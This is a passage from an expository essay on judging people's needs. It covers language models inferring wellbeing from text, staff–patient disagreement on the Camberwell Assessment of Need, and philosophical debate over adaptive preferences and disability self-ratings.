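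*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports a more successful attempt. Adults wrote about their mental health and, in a longer version, also about suicidal thoughts and medical history. This took less than five minutes. A model's estimates of how much support they needed correlated strongly with the judgements of experienced psychotherapists who had seen the patients' reports over time. In Bradshaw's terms, the model estimated normative need, the kind that experts define. It also had a great advantage over Ding and colleagues' models, because people had written the text to explain how they were.

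Records that someone else writes for another purpose are less informative. Doctors, for example, probably don't write about problems they never ask about. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* compared what software found in doctors' notes with 414 patients' survey answers about matters such as housing, transport, money and alcohol. The software's findings matched the answers of patients who reported no problem more consistently than those of patients who reported one. Of the reported problems, it was best at detecting alcohol use, which it found in 55% of the patients who reported it.

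### Is the limit in the models or in the records?

Optimists can point out that some of these errors come from flaws in the models. A better model should notice that a message about suicidal thoughts concerns a friend. Ding and colleagues' targeted search also produced closer estimates on seven of the eight questionnaires than a search that used the questionnaires' own wording, so relevant evidence had been available to the models. Pessimists reply that even a model that understood Ruth's messages perfectly would not know how she felt about them unless she had written it down.

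Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing either the model or the records while keeping the other the same. Ye and colleagues changed the model. They built Chiron from an open-weight model that was also among Ding and colleagues' ten. Before its special training, that model scored in the same range as the three frontier models, so greater general ability made little difference on these texts. Special training raised the correlation to 0.39, a real but small improvement.

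Bagdon and colleagues trained the same kind of model on authors' descriptions of the event instead of on the posts, after removing the words for the target emotions. The F1 score for identifying emotions rose from 0.51 to 0.60, so the model had been limited partly because the posts left out what had happened. But even with the descriptions, the model largely could not predict how the authors had judged the event. Its typical error on these appraisals fell only from 1.36 to 1.34 on a five-point scale. And since the descriptions came from the authors, even the improvement on emotions depended on their own accounts.

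Better retrieval through targeted search lowered closeness for support by 3.3 percentage points, perhaps because it found more of the kind messages that the models misread.

This evidence favours the pessimists on appraisals, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on what models can infer. Some people tell a friend that they feel alone, and others may write differently when they are lonely without mentioning it. No model can distinguish two people who would leave identical records, but the number of such pairs depends on what the records include. Ding and colleagues' models had one month of text from one platform. Longer records with images and voice might separate more people, and a frontier model might use them better. Researchers would still have to show that the model could identify who felt supported, not only that its predictions were close on average.

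### When the questionnaire may be wrong

These studies all treat self-report as the correct answer. Li and colleagues found that some writers' labels looked careless or wrong, but kept them because nobody else could verify what the writers had felt. If questionnaires are unreliable, a model might be more accurate than its scores indicate.

Random error in the questionnaire answers can explain only a little of why the correlations are low. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.7, the kind of correction used earlier for the story scores would raise a frontier model's correlation from 0.35 to about 0.42. Even with a very poor reliability of 0.5, the correlation for belonging would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07.

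Systematic error is a more serious possibility, because people answer differently depending on who asks and when. *Hospitalized patients' health‐related social needs* compared 413 patients' answers to the same questions when asked by hospital staff and by researchers. The researchers recorded a need for food in 68 patients, while the staff recorded one in only 37. Across all the needs, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. When the researchers used two different questionnaires themselves, kappa was 0.64 to 0.81 for food, housing and transport. A model that matched the answers given to either the staff or the researchers would therefore have been marked wrong for some patients if tested against the other set.

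The timing of self-ratings can matter too. El-Tawil and colleagues also used recordings of acted conversations, whose speakers had rated their feelings after watching themselves on video. These ratings agreed with observers' ratings far better than did the ratings other speakers gave immediately after their monologues (0.78 against about 0.3 for positive or negative feeling). Acting may explain part of the difference, but people who watch themselves on video are also judging partly from the outside. A model could therefore match their ratings well without getting closer to what they felt at the time.

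Other standards could replace the questionnaire, but they have faults too. *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* compared screening questionnaires, note-reading software and two other methods with reference measures in 1,252 patients, and none did very well for every need. Psychotherapists' judgements can serve as a standard for the need for mental health support, but the psychotherapists in the study of free-text responses also relied on patients' reports.

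The meaning of a mismatch between a model's inference and a person's self-report therefore depends on the question. Ding and colleagues accept that self-report is fallible, but argue that a questionnaire about whether support felt available partly measures the person's own appraisal. If a model infers from someone's emojis that she felt belonging, but she says she felt none, the inference doesn't show that she is wrong. She might be hiding the feeling or have misjudged it, but the emojis are weak evidence of that. To show that she was mistaken, an observer would need evidence independent of both the emojis and her report, such as a clear change in how she was doing when the contact stopped.

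A record of events can be more accurate than a person's memory of them. The participant who scored 0 on support was reporting that she had received no supportive messages in a month, but the model found several. If the model read them correctly, it was right that friends had sent them but wrong about how she would answer. She may have forgotten them or not regarded them as help. It isn't possible to tell which from the messages alone, but she could probably say if someone showed them to her and asked.

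## How often do care professionals and the people they serve disagree about needs?

Professionals and the people they care for often disagree about needs, even though a nurse or social worker can talk to the person and observe them for months, while a language model has only the text that somebody wrote. The professionals usually count more needs, and much of the difference comes from needs that the professional considers met and the person doesn't report having.

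### What the Camberwell assessment asks

Most of the evidence comes from the Camberwell Assessment of Need, an interview for people with severe mental illness that Phelan and colleagues published in 1995. It covers 22 areas of life, such as food, money, company, transport and psychotic symptoms (hearing voices, for example). The patient and a member of staff who knows them answer separately, and each gives every area one of three scores:

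- *0, no problem.*
- *1, met need.* The person has no problem, or only a moderate one, because of the help they are getting.
- *2, unmet need.* The person has a serious problem now, whether or not they are getting help.

"Need" here means a need for help. A man who cooks for himself scores 0 for food. If he can't cook but a care home feeds him well, he scores 1.

A score of 1 is therefore a claim about cause and effect. Suppose Paolo, an invented resident of a psychiatric home, takes medication and no longer hears voices. His nurse scores this as a met need, because she expects the voices to come back if he stops taking it. Paolo scores it as no problem. They agree about how he is today, but apparently not about whether he needs the medication. The best evidence would be what happened when he wasn't taking it.

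Or Paolo may not disagree with the nurse at all. Someone who has eaten three cooked meals a day for years may say that food is no problem without meaning that he could manage alone. The scores don't show which he means, so an interviewer would have to ask what he thinks would happen without the help.

Other combinations of scores involve different disagreements:

| Staff score | Patient score | What they seem to disagree about |
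|---|---|---|
| Met need | No problem | Whether the patient needs the help |
| Met need | Unmet need | Whether the help is enough |
| Unmet need | No problem | Whether anything is wrong |
| No problem | Unmet need | Whether anything is wrong |

Ruth's complaint that she is lonely despite her messages resembles the second row. If she said she could happily go a month without seeing anyone, she would be closer to Paolo in the first row.

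### Needs that only the staff see

*Needs for care of residents with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Martinelli, D'Addazio and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of 313 people living in Italian residential facilities with those of the professionals responsible for them about the residents' needs. The residents had been ill for 18 years on average, and 44% had lived in their facility for more than five years.

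Staff counted more needs than residents did, and more met needs. The gap was widest for health, where staff counted 2.6 needs per resident and residents counted 1.7. Staff counted significantly more met needs in every group of areas except social life, probably because services help less with friendship and sex than with medication and meals, so staff have less help to report. Staff and residents both found unmet needs most often in social life.

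Martinelli and colleagues measured agreement about unmet needs using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 for information about the illness and its treatment to 0.53 for childcare. It was 0.11 for self-care and a little under 0.5 for both accommodation and physical health. *The perception of needs for care in staff and patients* (Lasalvia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2000), an earlier study of 247 pairs of patients and staff, also found poor agreement, both on whether a need existed and on whether it was met.

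The Italian kappas don't capture disagreements like Paolo's because they measure only agreement on whether a need is unmet. A nurse who scores "met need" and a resident who scores "no problem" therefore count as agreeing.

In *Exploring Needs and Quality of Life of Forensic Psychiatric Inpatients*, Vorstenbosch and Castelletti (2020) calculated agreement both ways at a secure unit in northern Italy for people who had committed offences, mostly violent ones, while mentally ill. Using a 25-area version of the interview, clinicians counted an average of 12.5 needs per patient, while the 35 patients themselves counted an average of 7.1. Met needs made up more than three-quarters of the difference.

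For psychotic symptoms, the clinicians recorded a need in 32 of the 35 patients and thought treatment was meeting it in all but one. Only 15 patients said they had such a need. The two sides agreed moderately well on whether there was an *unmet* need (kappa 0.48), but much less on whether there was a need at all (kappa 0.14). A researcher who looked only at unmet needs would have missed this disagreement.

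### Equal totals, different people

Two sides can also report the same number of needs and still disagree about who has them. In the secure unit, clinicians found an unmet need for information in six patients, and six patients said they had one. But the published rate of agreement implies that only one patient was in both groups:

| | Patient says unmet | Patient does not say unmet |
|---|---|---|
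| **Clinician says unmet** | 1 | 5 |
| **Clinician does not say unmet** | 5 | 24 |

Patient and clinician agreed in 25 of 35 cases, or 71.4%, which sounds respectable. But if each side had picked six names at random, they would have agreed in about 71.6% of cases, mostly because they would both have left out the same people. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.714 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716) ≈ −0.01

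If the unit had used the clinicians' list to decide who should get a leaflet or a long talk with a doctor, it would have missed five of the six patients who wanted more information.

AshaRani, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Needs of patients with early psychosis*, found the same pattern across a whole assessment. In 106 patient-staff pairs from a programme in Singapore, patients counted 4.06 needs on average and staff counted 3.84, but agreement between them (kappa) was 0.40 or lower in most areas.

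Some of those low kappas are compatible with agreement about nearly everyone, because few people reported a need. For food, only seven patients and eleven staff members reported one, so at least 82% of pairs must have agreed that there was no need. Kappa was still only 0.03, because it depends heavily on whether those few reports were about the same patients. For alcohol, every patient said there was no need, so the researchers could not calculate kappa. A kappa near 0 is still a problem for the few people who do have the need, because the other side has probably not noticed it.

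In other areas, staff often didn't know whether a patient had a need. They marked sexual expression as "not known" for 64 of the 106 patients and intimate relationships for 22. Ten patients reported an unmet need in sexual expression, while staff reported this need for only two.

### Why some pairs agree more than others

Agreement was much higher in a Polish study of older people living at home. In *Assessing the Needs of Elderly People in a Home Environment*, Szewczyczak, Talarska and colleagues (2025) used a 24-area version of the interview to assess 193 people aged 75 or over. Average kappa between the older people and a nurse was 0.69. For the 97 who lived with a caregiver, average kappa with that caregiver was 0.72.

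The gap in totals can also be small in psychiatric care. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Impact of Recovery-Oriented Practices* (2025), a pilot study in an Italian community mental health service, staff counted only one more need than the 25 service users did. The table compares the pilot's starting figures with those from the other studies.

| Setting | Needs, by professional | Needs, by the person | Unmet, by professional | Unmet, by the person |
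|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure unit, Italy | 12.5 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Community service, Italy | 10.8 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Older people at home, Poland | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Early psychosis, Singapore | 3.8 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Agreement in Poland may have been high partly because the two ratings weren't independent. The same nurse interviewed the older people and gave the professional's rating. If a woman had just said she managed the housework, the nurse would probably have taken this into account. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians in the Italian secure unit also assessed their own patients, and agreed with them much less.

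The secure unit's patients may have had more reason to play down their needs. They were talking to the clinicians treating them, and Vorstenbosch and Castelletti suspect that some wanted to seem well to improve their legal position. *Quality of Life and Unmet Need in People with Psychosis* (Lambri, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) suggests similar motives among 110 people in supported housing and rehabilitation units in London and their keyworkers, the staff assigned to individual residents. Keyworkers tended to count more needs than the residents did. Residents may have worried that admitting to needs would get them moved somewhere more restrictive, while keyworkers may have counted generously to secure scarce resources for them. Neither study tested these motives. If these explanations are right, some of the apparent disagreement reflects what each side was willing to report, and their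 beliefs may differ less than their answers.

A diagnosis of psychosis clearly doesn't mean that someone will deny needing help, although some people with psychosis don't recognise that they are ill. The disagreement therefore can't simply be put down to psychosis itself. In the Singapore study, 99 of the 106 patients reported a need concerning psychotic symptoms, and most of them said it was met. Staff reported such a need for only 90. These patients were past the acute phase of their illness and had volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually willing to accept treatment.

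Agreement also depends on how much the professional can see. In Poland, the nurse and the older people agreed well about housework, food and mobility, but poorly about intimate relationships and physical health, the latter perhaps because pain and tiredness are hard to see. How visible a need is can also vary by setting. On whether patients had a need concerning their sex lives, kappa was 0.82 in the secure unit, compared with 0.04 in Singapore. Staff who run a closed ward know a lot about what its patients can't do, but staff at an outpatient clinic have to ask patients about their lives.

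None of these studies changed one factor while holding the others constant, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Explanations are also easy to invent afterwards. Martinelli and colleagues attribute the poor agreement on self-care to residents overestimating how well they look after themselves. If that were so, staff should have reported more unmet self-care needs than residents did, but in the study's results, staff rated these needs lower.

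### Whose ratings predict quality of life?

Agreement figures don't show which side is right, but comparing how well each side's ratings predict how people fare can help. Lasalvia, Bonetto and colleagues (2005), in *Listening to patients' needs to improve their subjective quality of life*, followed patients of a community mental health service in Verona for four years. Quality of life tended to improve for patients who reported fewer unmet social needs than before, and for those whose clinical condition improved. Changes in the needs that staff reported were not associated with changes in quality of life. The researchers concluded that services should actively address the needs patients report.

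But the patients had rated both their needs and their quality of life, which could create a link between the two. The quality-of-life questionnaire covers satisfaction with social relations, and the needs interview covers company. A patient who has become lonelier will probably give a worse answer to both, so the link partly reflects consistent answers to similar questions.

Patients' mood could also affect their answers about both needs and quality of life. Suppose that mood on the day accounts for a third of the variation in each set of answers. The two would then have a correlation of about −0.33 even if needs and quality of life were unrelated. Staff ratings would not show this false link, because the patient's mood doesn't affect them in the same way.

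The Verona study is partly protected against this problem. It compared changes, so a patient who always complains would not have distorted the result, and it accounted for changes in clinical condition. But someone can be in a better mood at the second interview without having fewer symptoms.

Martinelli and colleagues reduced the influence of any one day by measuring mood repeatedly. For a week, a phone app prompted 56 of their residents eight times a day to rate how happy, sad, relaxed or nervous they felt at that moment. The analysis adjusted for age, sex and symptom severity. Residents who counted more unmet needs reported less positive moods, with a coefficient of −0.62, where 0 means no link. The number of unmet needs that staff counted did not significantly predict positive mood.

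This looks like a victory for the residents' ratings, but other results from the same week are less one-sided. Both totals predicted negative mood, although the link was weaker for staff (0.12, against 0.29 for residents). For unmet *health* needs, the two sides did about equally well:

| Unmet health needs, as counted by | Link with positive mood | Link with negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | −0.41 | 0.38 |
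| Staff | −0.32 | 0.39 |

The links between staff's answers and residents' answers can't come from one person answering both sets of questions, so staff must have known something about how the residents were doing. The links among residents' own answers may be partly inflated, because a generally gloomy outlook could affect both sets, and a week of phone prompts does not correct for that. The researchers also tested many combinations of needs, moods and activities without having published a detailed plan for this analysis, so some of the results could be due to chance.

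In the Italian secure unit, the clinicians' count of unmet needs predicted how patients rated their own quality of life at least as well as the patients' count did (correlations of −0.58 and −0.47). With only 35 patients, this difference is too small to show that the clinicians were better judges. But if patients' ratings did well in other studies only because the same person had answered both questionnaires, they should have had an advantage here too. However, the clinicians had carried out the assessments and helped some patients fill in the quality-of-life questionnaire, so they may have known how content each patient said he was.

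Another difference is that Vorstenbosch and Castelletti compared patients in the secure unit with one another at one time, while Lasalvia and colleagues looked at how each patient in Verona changed. A nurse might know that Paolo is worse off than the man in the next room but not notice that Paolo has made a friend since last year. Her ratings would then predict who has the lower quality of life, but not whose quality of life has improved.

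### Outcomes that somebody else rated

A fairer comparison would use outcomes that the patient did not rate. Lasalvia, Bonetto and colleagues (2008) come closest in *Does staff-patient agreement on needs for care predict a better mental health outcome?* They measured how well 188 patients of a community mental health service agreed with staff about the patients' needs, and assessed the patients again four years later. Patients rated their quality of life and satisfaction with the service, while clinicians rated symptoms, social disability and general functioning. Better agreement at the start predicted better results on both the patients' and the clinicians' ratings, after the researchers adjusted for patients' backgrounds, use of services and changes in clinical condition.

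A patient's mood can't explain the clinicians' ratings, so this result does not have the weakness of the 2005 study. However, it concerns agreement, and the patient could just as easily have adopted the clinician's view as the clinician the patient's. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the patient's account when the two conflict.

It also doesn't show why agreement went with better outcomes. Perhaps staff who agree with a patient work on the right problems, or patients cooperate more with a plan that matches their own view. But some patients, such as those with simpler problems, may be both easier to understand and more likely to recover. Clinicians may also view patients who agree with them more favourably, so replacing the patient's ratings with the clinician's removes one possible bias but introduces another.

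Outcomes that neither side rates, such as hospital admissions or whether someone keeps their home, would avoid both biases. Researchers could test whether needs reported only by patients predict these outcomes better than needs reported only by staff. They would still have to account for staff often acting on the needs they see. If a nurse correctly spots that Paolo is at risk and prevents a relapse, her rating will look mistaken because he didn't relapse.

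### When relatives answer for the patient

Some patients can't describe their own needs. Plinke, Buchbinder and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Palliative Care Needs and Mental Health Outcomes Among Family Members*, studied 209 people in intensive care in Seattle with severe brain injuries, mostly from strokes. Clinicians and a family member separately completed a checklist of needs for palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering and support seriously ill patients and their families. Its four items covered support for the family or patient, pain and other symptoms, concerns about prognosis or treatment, and whether the goals of care needed another discussion.

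Clinicians identified at least one need for 52.6% of patients, and families did so for 88.2%. They agreed in 52% of cases, about what chance would produce given how often each group found a need (kappa = −0.007). Unlike the professionals in most of the psychiatric studies, the clinicians counted fewer needs than the families did, but they more often saw a need to reconsider the goals of care.

A relative, like a doctor, observes the patient's pain from the outside, so neither rating is the patient's own account. But some items concerned the relative's own needs, such as help with coping, and on those the relative was reporting their own experience. The 88.2% figure combines both kinds of item, so it doesn't show how well families judged what the patients needed.

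At follow-up, about five months later on average, relatives who had identified a need scored about 0.8 points higher for symptoms of depression, on a scale from 0 to 6, than those who had not. The same-rater objection applies again, because the same relatives completed both the checklist and the depression questionnaire. But families' checklist answers had no clear link with depression when they first gave them, so depressed relatives are unlikely to have just ticked more boxes.

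When clinicians had identified a need, relatives later scored about 17 points higher out of 100 on regret about their decisions. They were also 74% more likely, at the time of the checklist, to think that the patient's care did not match what the patient would have wanted. Clinicians identified the needs and relatives reported the regret and the mismatch, so the clinicians had apparently noticed something that mattered to families. The families' own ratings did not predict either result.

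This is weak evidence that each side had information the other lacked. Only 24 families had identified no need, and fewer of them answered the later questionnaires, so the finding about depression depends on a small comparison group. Plinke and colleagues also tested many outcomes and describe the study as exploratory.

### What counts as unmet?

Disagreement about how many people have unmet needs comes partly from how researchers define the term. *Defining and measuring unmet palliative care needs among people with life-limiting illness* (Johansson, Diggle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies. Thirty-six (51%) gave no definition of an unmet need, and only 11 gave an explicit one. The studies measured unmet need by counting patients' symptoms and concerns, by checking whether patients had access to services such as specialist palliative care, or by asking whether the care they received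 had dealt with their problems.

These methods can give different answers about one person. Suppose Helen has advanced cancer, and tablets from her family doctor keep her pain at a level she is content with. She has never seen a palliative specialist. A study that counts symptoms may record her pain as an unmet need, and a study of access may record one because she hasn't seen a specialist. If a researcher asks Helen whether her care has dealt with the pain, she will probably say yes. She and the researchers could appear to disagree about her needs even if they agree on every fact about her treatment.

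In an earlier review cited by Johansson and colleagues, estimates of the share of people with cancer who have unmet needs range from 1% to 93%. Differences in method help explain this range. Only two of the 61 original studies in the 2026 review reported involving patients or the public in the research, for example in developing the questions.

Johansson and colleagues also classify the studies by Bradshaw's four kinds of need, but they use "felt need" more loosely than he did. Their category includes patients' own views, but also bereaved relatives' reports of a patient's last weeks and, for one Japanese study, care staff's reports of patients' symptoms. Readers who saw only the label would wrongly assume that all these reports came from the patients themselves.

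## Whose account should stand when the two conflict?

When a nurse and a patient disagree about what the patient needs, they may be arguing about who is right or about who should decide. These are different questions, because an observer can know more about a person's need than the person does and still have no right to act on that knowledge. They are easy to confuse because either way someone has to choose whose word to take.

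### Being right and having the right to decide

Omar, an invented patient, has failing kidneys. His doctor says he needs dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, typically for about three hours, three times a week. Omar feels only a little tired and doesn't believe he needs it. He also says life on dialysis would be miserable.

The doctor is the better judge of whether Omar's kidneys are failing, since blood tests are a more reliable sign of that than tiredness. Omar is probably wrong about the misery too. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, a handheld computer prompted everyone several times a day to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards they estimated what their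 mood would be in other circumstances.

| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated mood with a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated mood if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The patients were in a fairly good mood on average, and the small difference between them and the healthy people could be due to chance. The healthy people expected dialysis to put them in a bad mood most of the time, as Omar does.

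If Omar understands all this and still refuses, most people would say the decision is his, as long as he has the mental capacity to make it. He keeps that right even though he is the worse judge of the facts. A six-year-old with a stomach ache, by contrast, knows best where it hurts, but her parents decide whether she has an operation.

The decision is Omar's because the needles would go into his arm and dialysis would take up hours of his week. This is a firmer basis than his knowing what is good for him, as people usually do, because a right that depended only on such knowledge would be lost whenever somebody else clearly knew better. He may also care about things he would have to give up for dialysis, such as long trips abroad, and no blood test can show how much they should matter to him.

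This right doesn't make Omar correct, so his doctor can keep telling him that he is mistaken. It also doesn't oblige anyone to give him whatever he would prefer instead of dialysis.

### The scholars who wanted a library

Several philosophers hold that a person's needs do not depend on the person's opinion of them. For Wiggins, a need matters most morally when going without would be bad, the need itself cannot be changed, and hardly anything else would do instead. Omar's need for dialysis fits this description, since he will die without it unless he gets a transplant. Garrett Thomson similarly distinguishes basic needs from needs that derive from some further purpose. Doyal and Gough name two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, by which they mean the mental ability to weigh up options and pick one. They regard both as preconditions for taking part in any form of life.

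On all three theories, a person can be wrong about a need. That is hard to deny for needs such as vitamin D, but it doesn't follow that others should provide whatever a person needs most. In James Griffin's counterexample, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of scholars can have either a library extension or exercise equipment. They need exercise for their health but only want the library extension. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone is obliged to provide the equipment when the scholars value the library extension more.

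The scholars can accept that they need exercise and still care more about their books, without being wrong about any fact. So even when everyone agrees on what a person needs, someone has to judge how much the need matters compared with other things in that person's life. Griffin leaves this judgement to that person.

A defender of objective needs could reply that the example is persuasive because little harm is involved, since the scholars can go for a walk. If the choice were between the library and heating in a cold winter, a donor might reasonably hesitate to pay for the library.

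We also can't infer much from the example about what strangers owe. In 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people may have a strong duty to help him eat, but they don't have an equally strong duty to help with the monument, even though he cares about it more. The two examples are compatible because Griffin's scholars are choosing between two things already on offer, while Scanlon's man is asking others for help. People can have the final say over how to use what they have even if their strong preferences don't always oblige others to help.

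Critics of distribution by need worry that it gives power to officials, who could use people's "real" needs to justify almost any interference. The usual answer is to let the people in need help decide what they need, as Doyal and Gough recommend. Another reason for caution is that their list of needs includes the ability to deliberate and choose as well as health. An official who constantly made people's decisions for them to protect their health might weaken that ability. Self-determination theory treats acting willingly as a need, which implies that even a single act of coercion does some harm.

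### Deferring to the person, and a mixed view

The opposite position, that the person's own account should always stand, is false as a claim about facts, because someone with rickets can sincerely deny needing vitamin D. It is more plausible as a rule that observers should act as if people were right about their needs, because the alternative invites abuse. The rule works badly when people don't know what else is available. Some of Bradshaw's elderly residents, for example, might never have heard of an alternative to their housing and so say they were content with it.

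A mixed view is that the need is objective, but whether it is met depends partly on the person's experience. How much varies from need to need. Whether someone has enough vitamin D doesn't depend on their experience at all, whether their pain has been relieved depends on it almost entirely, and whether they have enough company is somewhere in between.

On this view, Ruth's loneliness is good evidence that her need for company is unmet, but if she stopped feeling lonely, that alone would not prove the need was met. To show that it was, she and her brother would need both her report and evidence about any harms of isolation that she can't feel.

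Fardell (2022) argues in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* that objective needs can differ from person to person. Some people are so committed to a vocation, a relationship or a cause that nothing else could make up for losing it. Fardell uses the term "personal need" for what such a commitment requires. The need is objective in the sense that the person can be wrong about it and cannot simply decide to stop having it. But other people may not share it, so an official working from a list of universal human needs would miss it.

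A painter's need to paint could be of this kind. Fardell argues that a need based on a genuine commitment does not depend on the person continuing to want to pursue it. Many other plans, including ones people sincerely adopt, can be dropped at will, and Fardell accepts that people need to pursue those only as long as they want to. A friend may notice before the painter does that she cannot cope whenever she stops working. To recognise a need like this, an observer has to learn about a particular person's life, and that person usually has most of the evidence. Fardell does not claim that other people must always help to meet such needs.

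### Wanting only what one can get

People who have got used to very little are the hardest cases for anyone who trusts people's own accounts. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster modelled them on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, explains that for Elster the fault lies in how the fox's preference came about. It changed without his noticing, because the grapes were out of reach. Deliberately developing a taste for fruit on lower branches would have been sensible planning.

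Amartya Sen raised a related problem about poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and homeless can still rate high on happiness if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen therefore rejected happiness as the measure of how well people are doing. His examples are not much like the fox. Begon points out that many of the people Sen describes know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it, so they are not fooling themselves.

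Martha Nussbaum objected that unconscious adjustment of preferences is often good. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she is presumably no worse off for having stopped wanting that. In her view, a preference is suspect because of its content, when it is for something people should not prefer, such as ignorance over education, or a life without one of the central opportunities she thinks everyone should have.

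Elizabeth Barnes replied that this test assumes the answer when applied to disability. If the list of central opportunities already implies that a disabled life is worse, then any disabled person's preference for her current life is suspect, and nothing she says about it can count as evidence. Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, adds that a preference's content alone cannot settle whether to trust it. A member of a religious order and a woman in an oppressive society might both want to live with few possessions. People trust the first preference more because the member of the order had alternatives and knew about them.

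Ben Colburn's version of the idea gives observers something to check. He holds that a preference is adaptive if its cause has to stay hidden to work. Suppose a woman gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, but she believes she simply lost interest. She rejects the teacher's view of women, so if she learned what had happened, she could no longer accept it as her reason. She would either find a different reason for her choice or change her mind. But the check fails for someone who has completely absorbed the view that people like her are not worthy of an education, because she could learn exactly where the belief came from and still agree with it.

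Begon proposes asking what the preference is supposed to be evidence of. A person's choice can be a good guide to what is best for her in her circumstances but a poor guide to what society owes her. For example, a disabled student might turn down university because the universities near her make no provision for disabled people. She may be right that going would make her unhappy, but an official would be wrong to conclude that disabled people don't need higher education, because she might have loved to go to an accessible university.

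Serene Khader, who writes about development work with poor women, set narrower criteria in 2011. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, developed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. The last criterion makes the diagnosis testable, because an observer can improve the person's circumstances and see whether the preference changes.

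Khader also argues that diagnosing adaptive preferences is a reason to talk with the person about what she wants and why, but doesn't entitle anyone to take over her decisions. She warns against assuming that people with adaptive preferences think less about their lives than everyone else does. Many are choosing the best of the bad options they have. A woman may agree to genital cutting because she cannot marry without it and cannot support herself unless she marries. An outsider who concludes that she values the cutting has mistaken a trade-off for a preference, and changing her mind about it wouldn't give her another way to earn a living. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

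If Ruth said that she had no interest in company, her brother would need more than his own disbelief. He would need evidence that isolation was harming her, that she lost interest when company was unavailable, and that she would probably regain it if she had friends nearby. Even then, Khader's approach would support inviting her to dinner and asking her about it, but not enrolling her in a club against her will. Ruth actually says that she is lonely, so the idea of adaptation doesn't help her brother, because it gives much less reason to doubt people who say they don't have enough than people who say they do.

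### Ratings by people with severe disabilities

Disability is a good test because outsiders and disabled people often disagree. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 practising doctors in the United States, and 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people tend to be more positive. In a 1999 report on interviews with 153 people with a range of disabilities, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this mismatch the "disability paradox". According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

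That figure does not show that the doctors were wrong. Nearly half of the interviewees did not give such a rating. The doctors were also making a comparison, and most disabled people could have good lives even if their lives were, on average, worse than those of people without disabilities. The dialysis study is more informative because it had a comparison group.

Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves people fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54%), but 26 left out answers the researchers needed, so the results cover 65 people, all of whom had been locked in for more than a year.

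Each person rated their present well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their life) to +5 (as good as the best period before they became locked in). Bruno and colleagues counted people who gave a rating of 0 or above as happy. 47 people (72%) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 were unhappy, with a median of −4.

The 72% may be too high, because people who left out the quality-of-life questions tended to be in more pain, and those who never replied may have been the worst off. The share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 people missing from the results were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. The survey therefore does not establish that most members of the association were happy, let alone most people with the condition. But even 28% is a lot for a condition in which many outsiders assume that life is not worth living.

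Helpers may also have introduced error. Most respondents depended on a carer to write down their answers, and may not have wanted to seem unhappy or ungrateful in front of that person. The researchers asked helpers not to influence the answers but could not check whether they complied.

The respondents' wishes about treatment make their happiness ratings harder to interpret. Only about half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. The others may have valued their lives but dreaded surviving another catastrophe with even less ability to communicate, or some may have been less happy than they said. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

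Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association for six years. They sent 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back (34%). Thirty-nine of these people replied again in 2013, but only 30, or 15% of the 197, had rated their quality of life both times. Of those 30, eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten gave the same rating and nine gave a lower one. Rousseau and colleagues combine the first two groups as 70% "stable/improved", a category that would include someone who was miserable in both years.

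### Adaptation or ignorance?

One explanation of these ratings is that people adapt to their condition. Another is that outsiders don't know what living with it is like. The two explanations are compatible, and the dialysis study supports both. The patients' moods were close to normal, which suggests that they had adapted, and the healthy people had not expected this.

Riis and colleagues asked patients about their mood at the time, on dozens of occasions, which reduced the risk that they would forget bad moments or put a brave face on things. The patients' later recollections of the week matched those ratings on average, while the healthy people remembered their week as slightly worse than they had rated it. Only 35% of the eligible patients had agreed to take part, but about 100 of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was almost the same, at 0.74. The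 study can't rule out that "very pleasant" means something milder to a person who has been ill for years.

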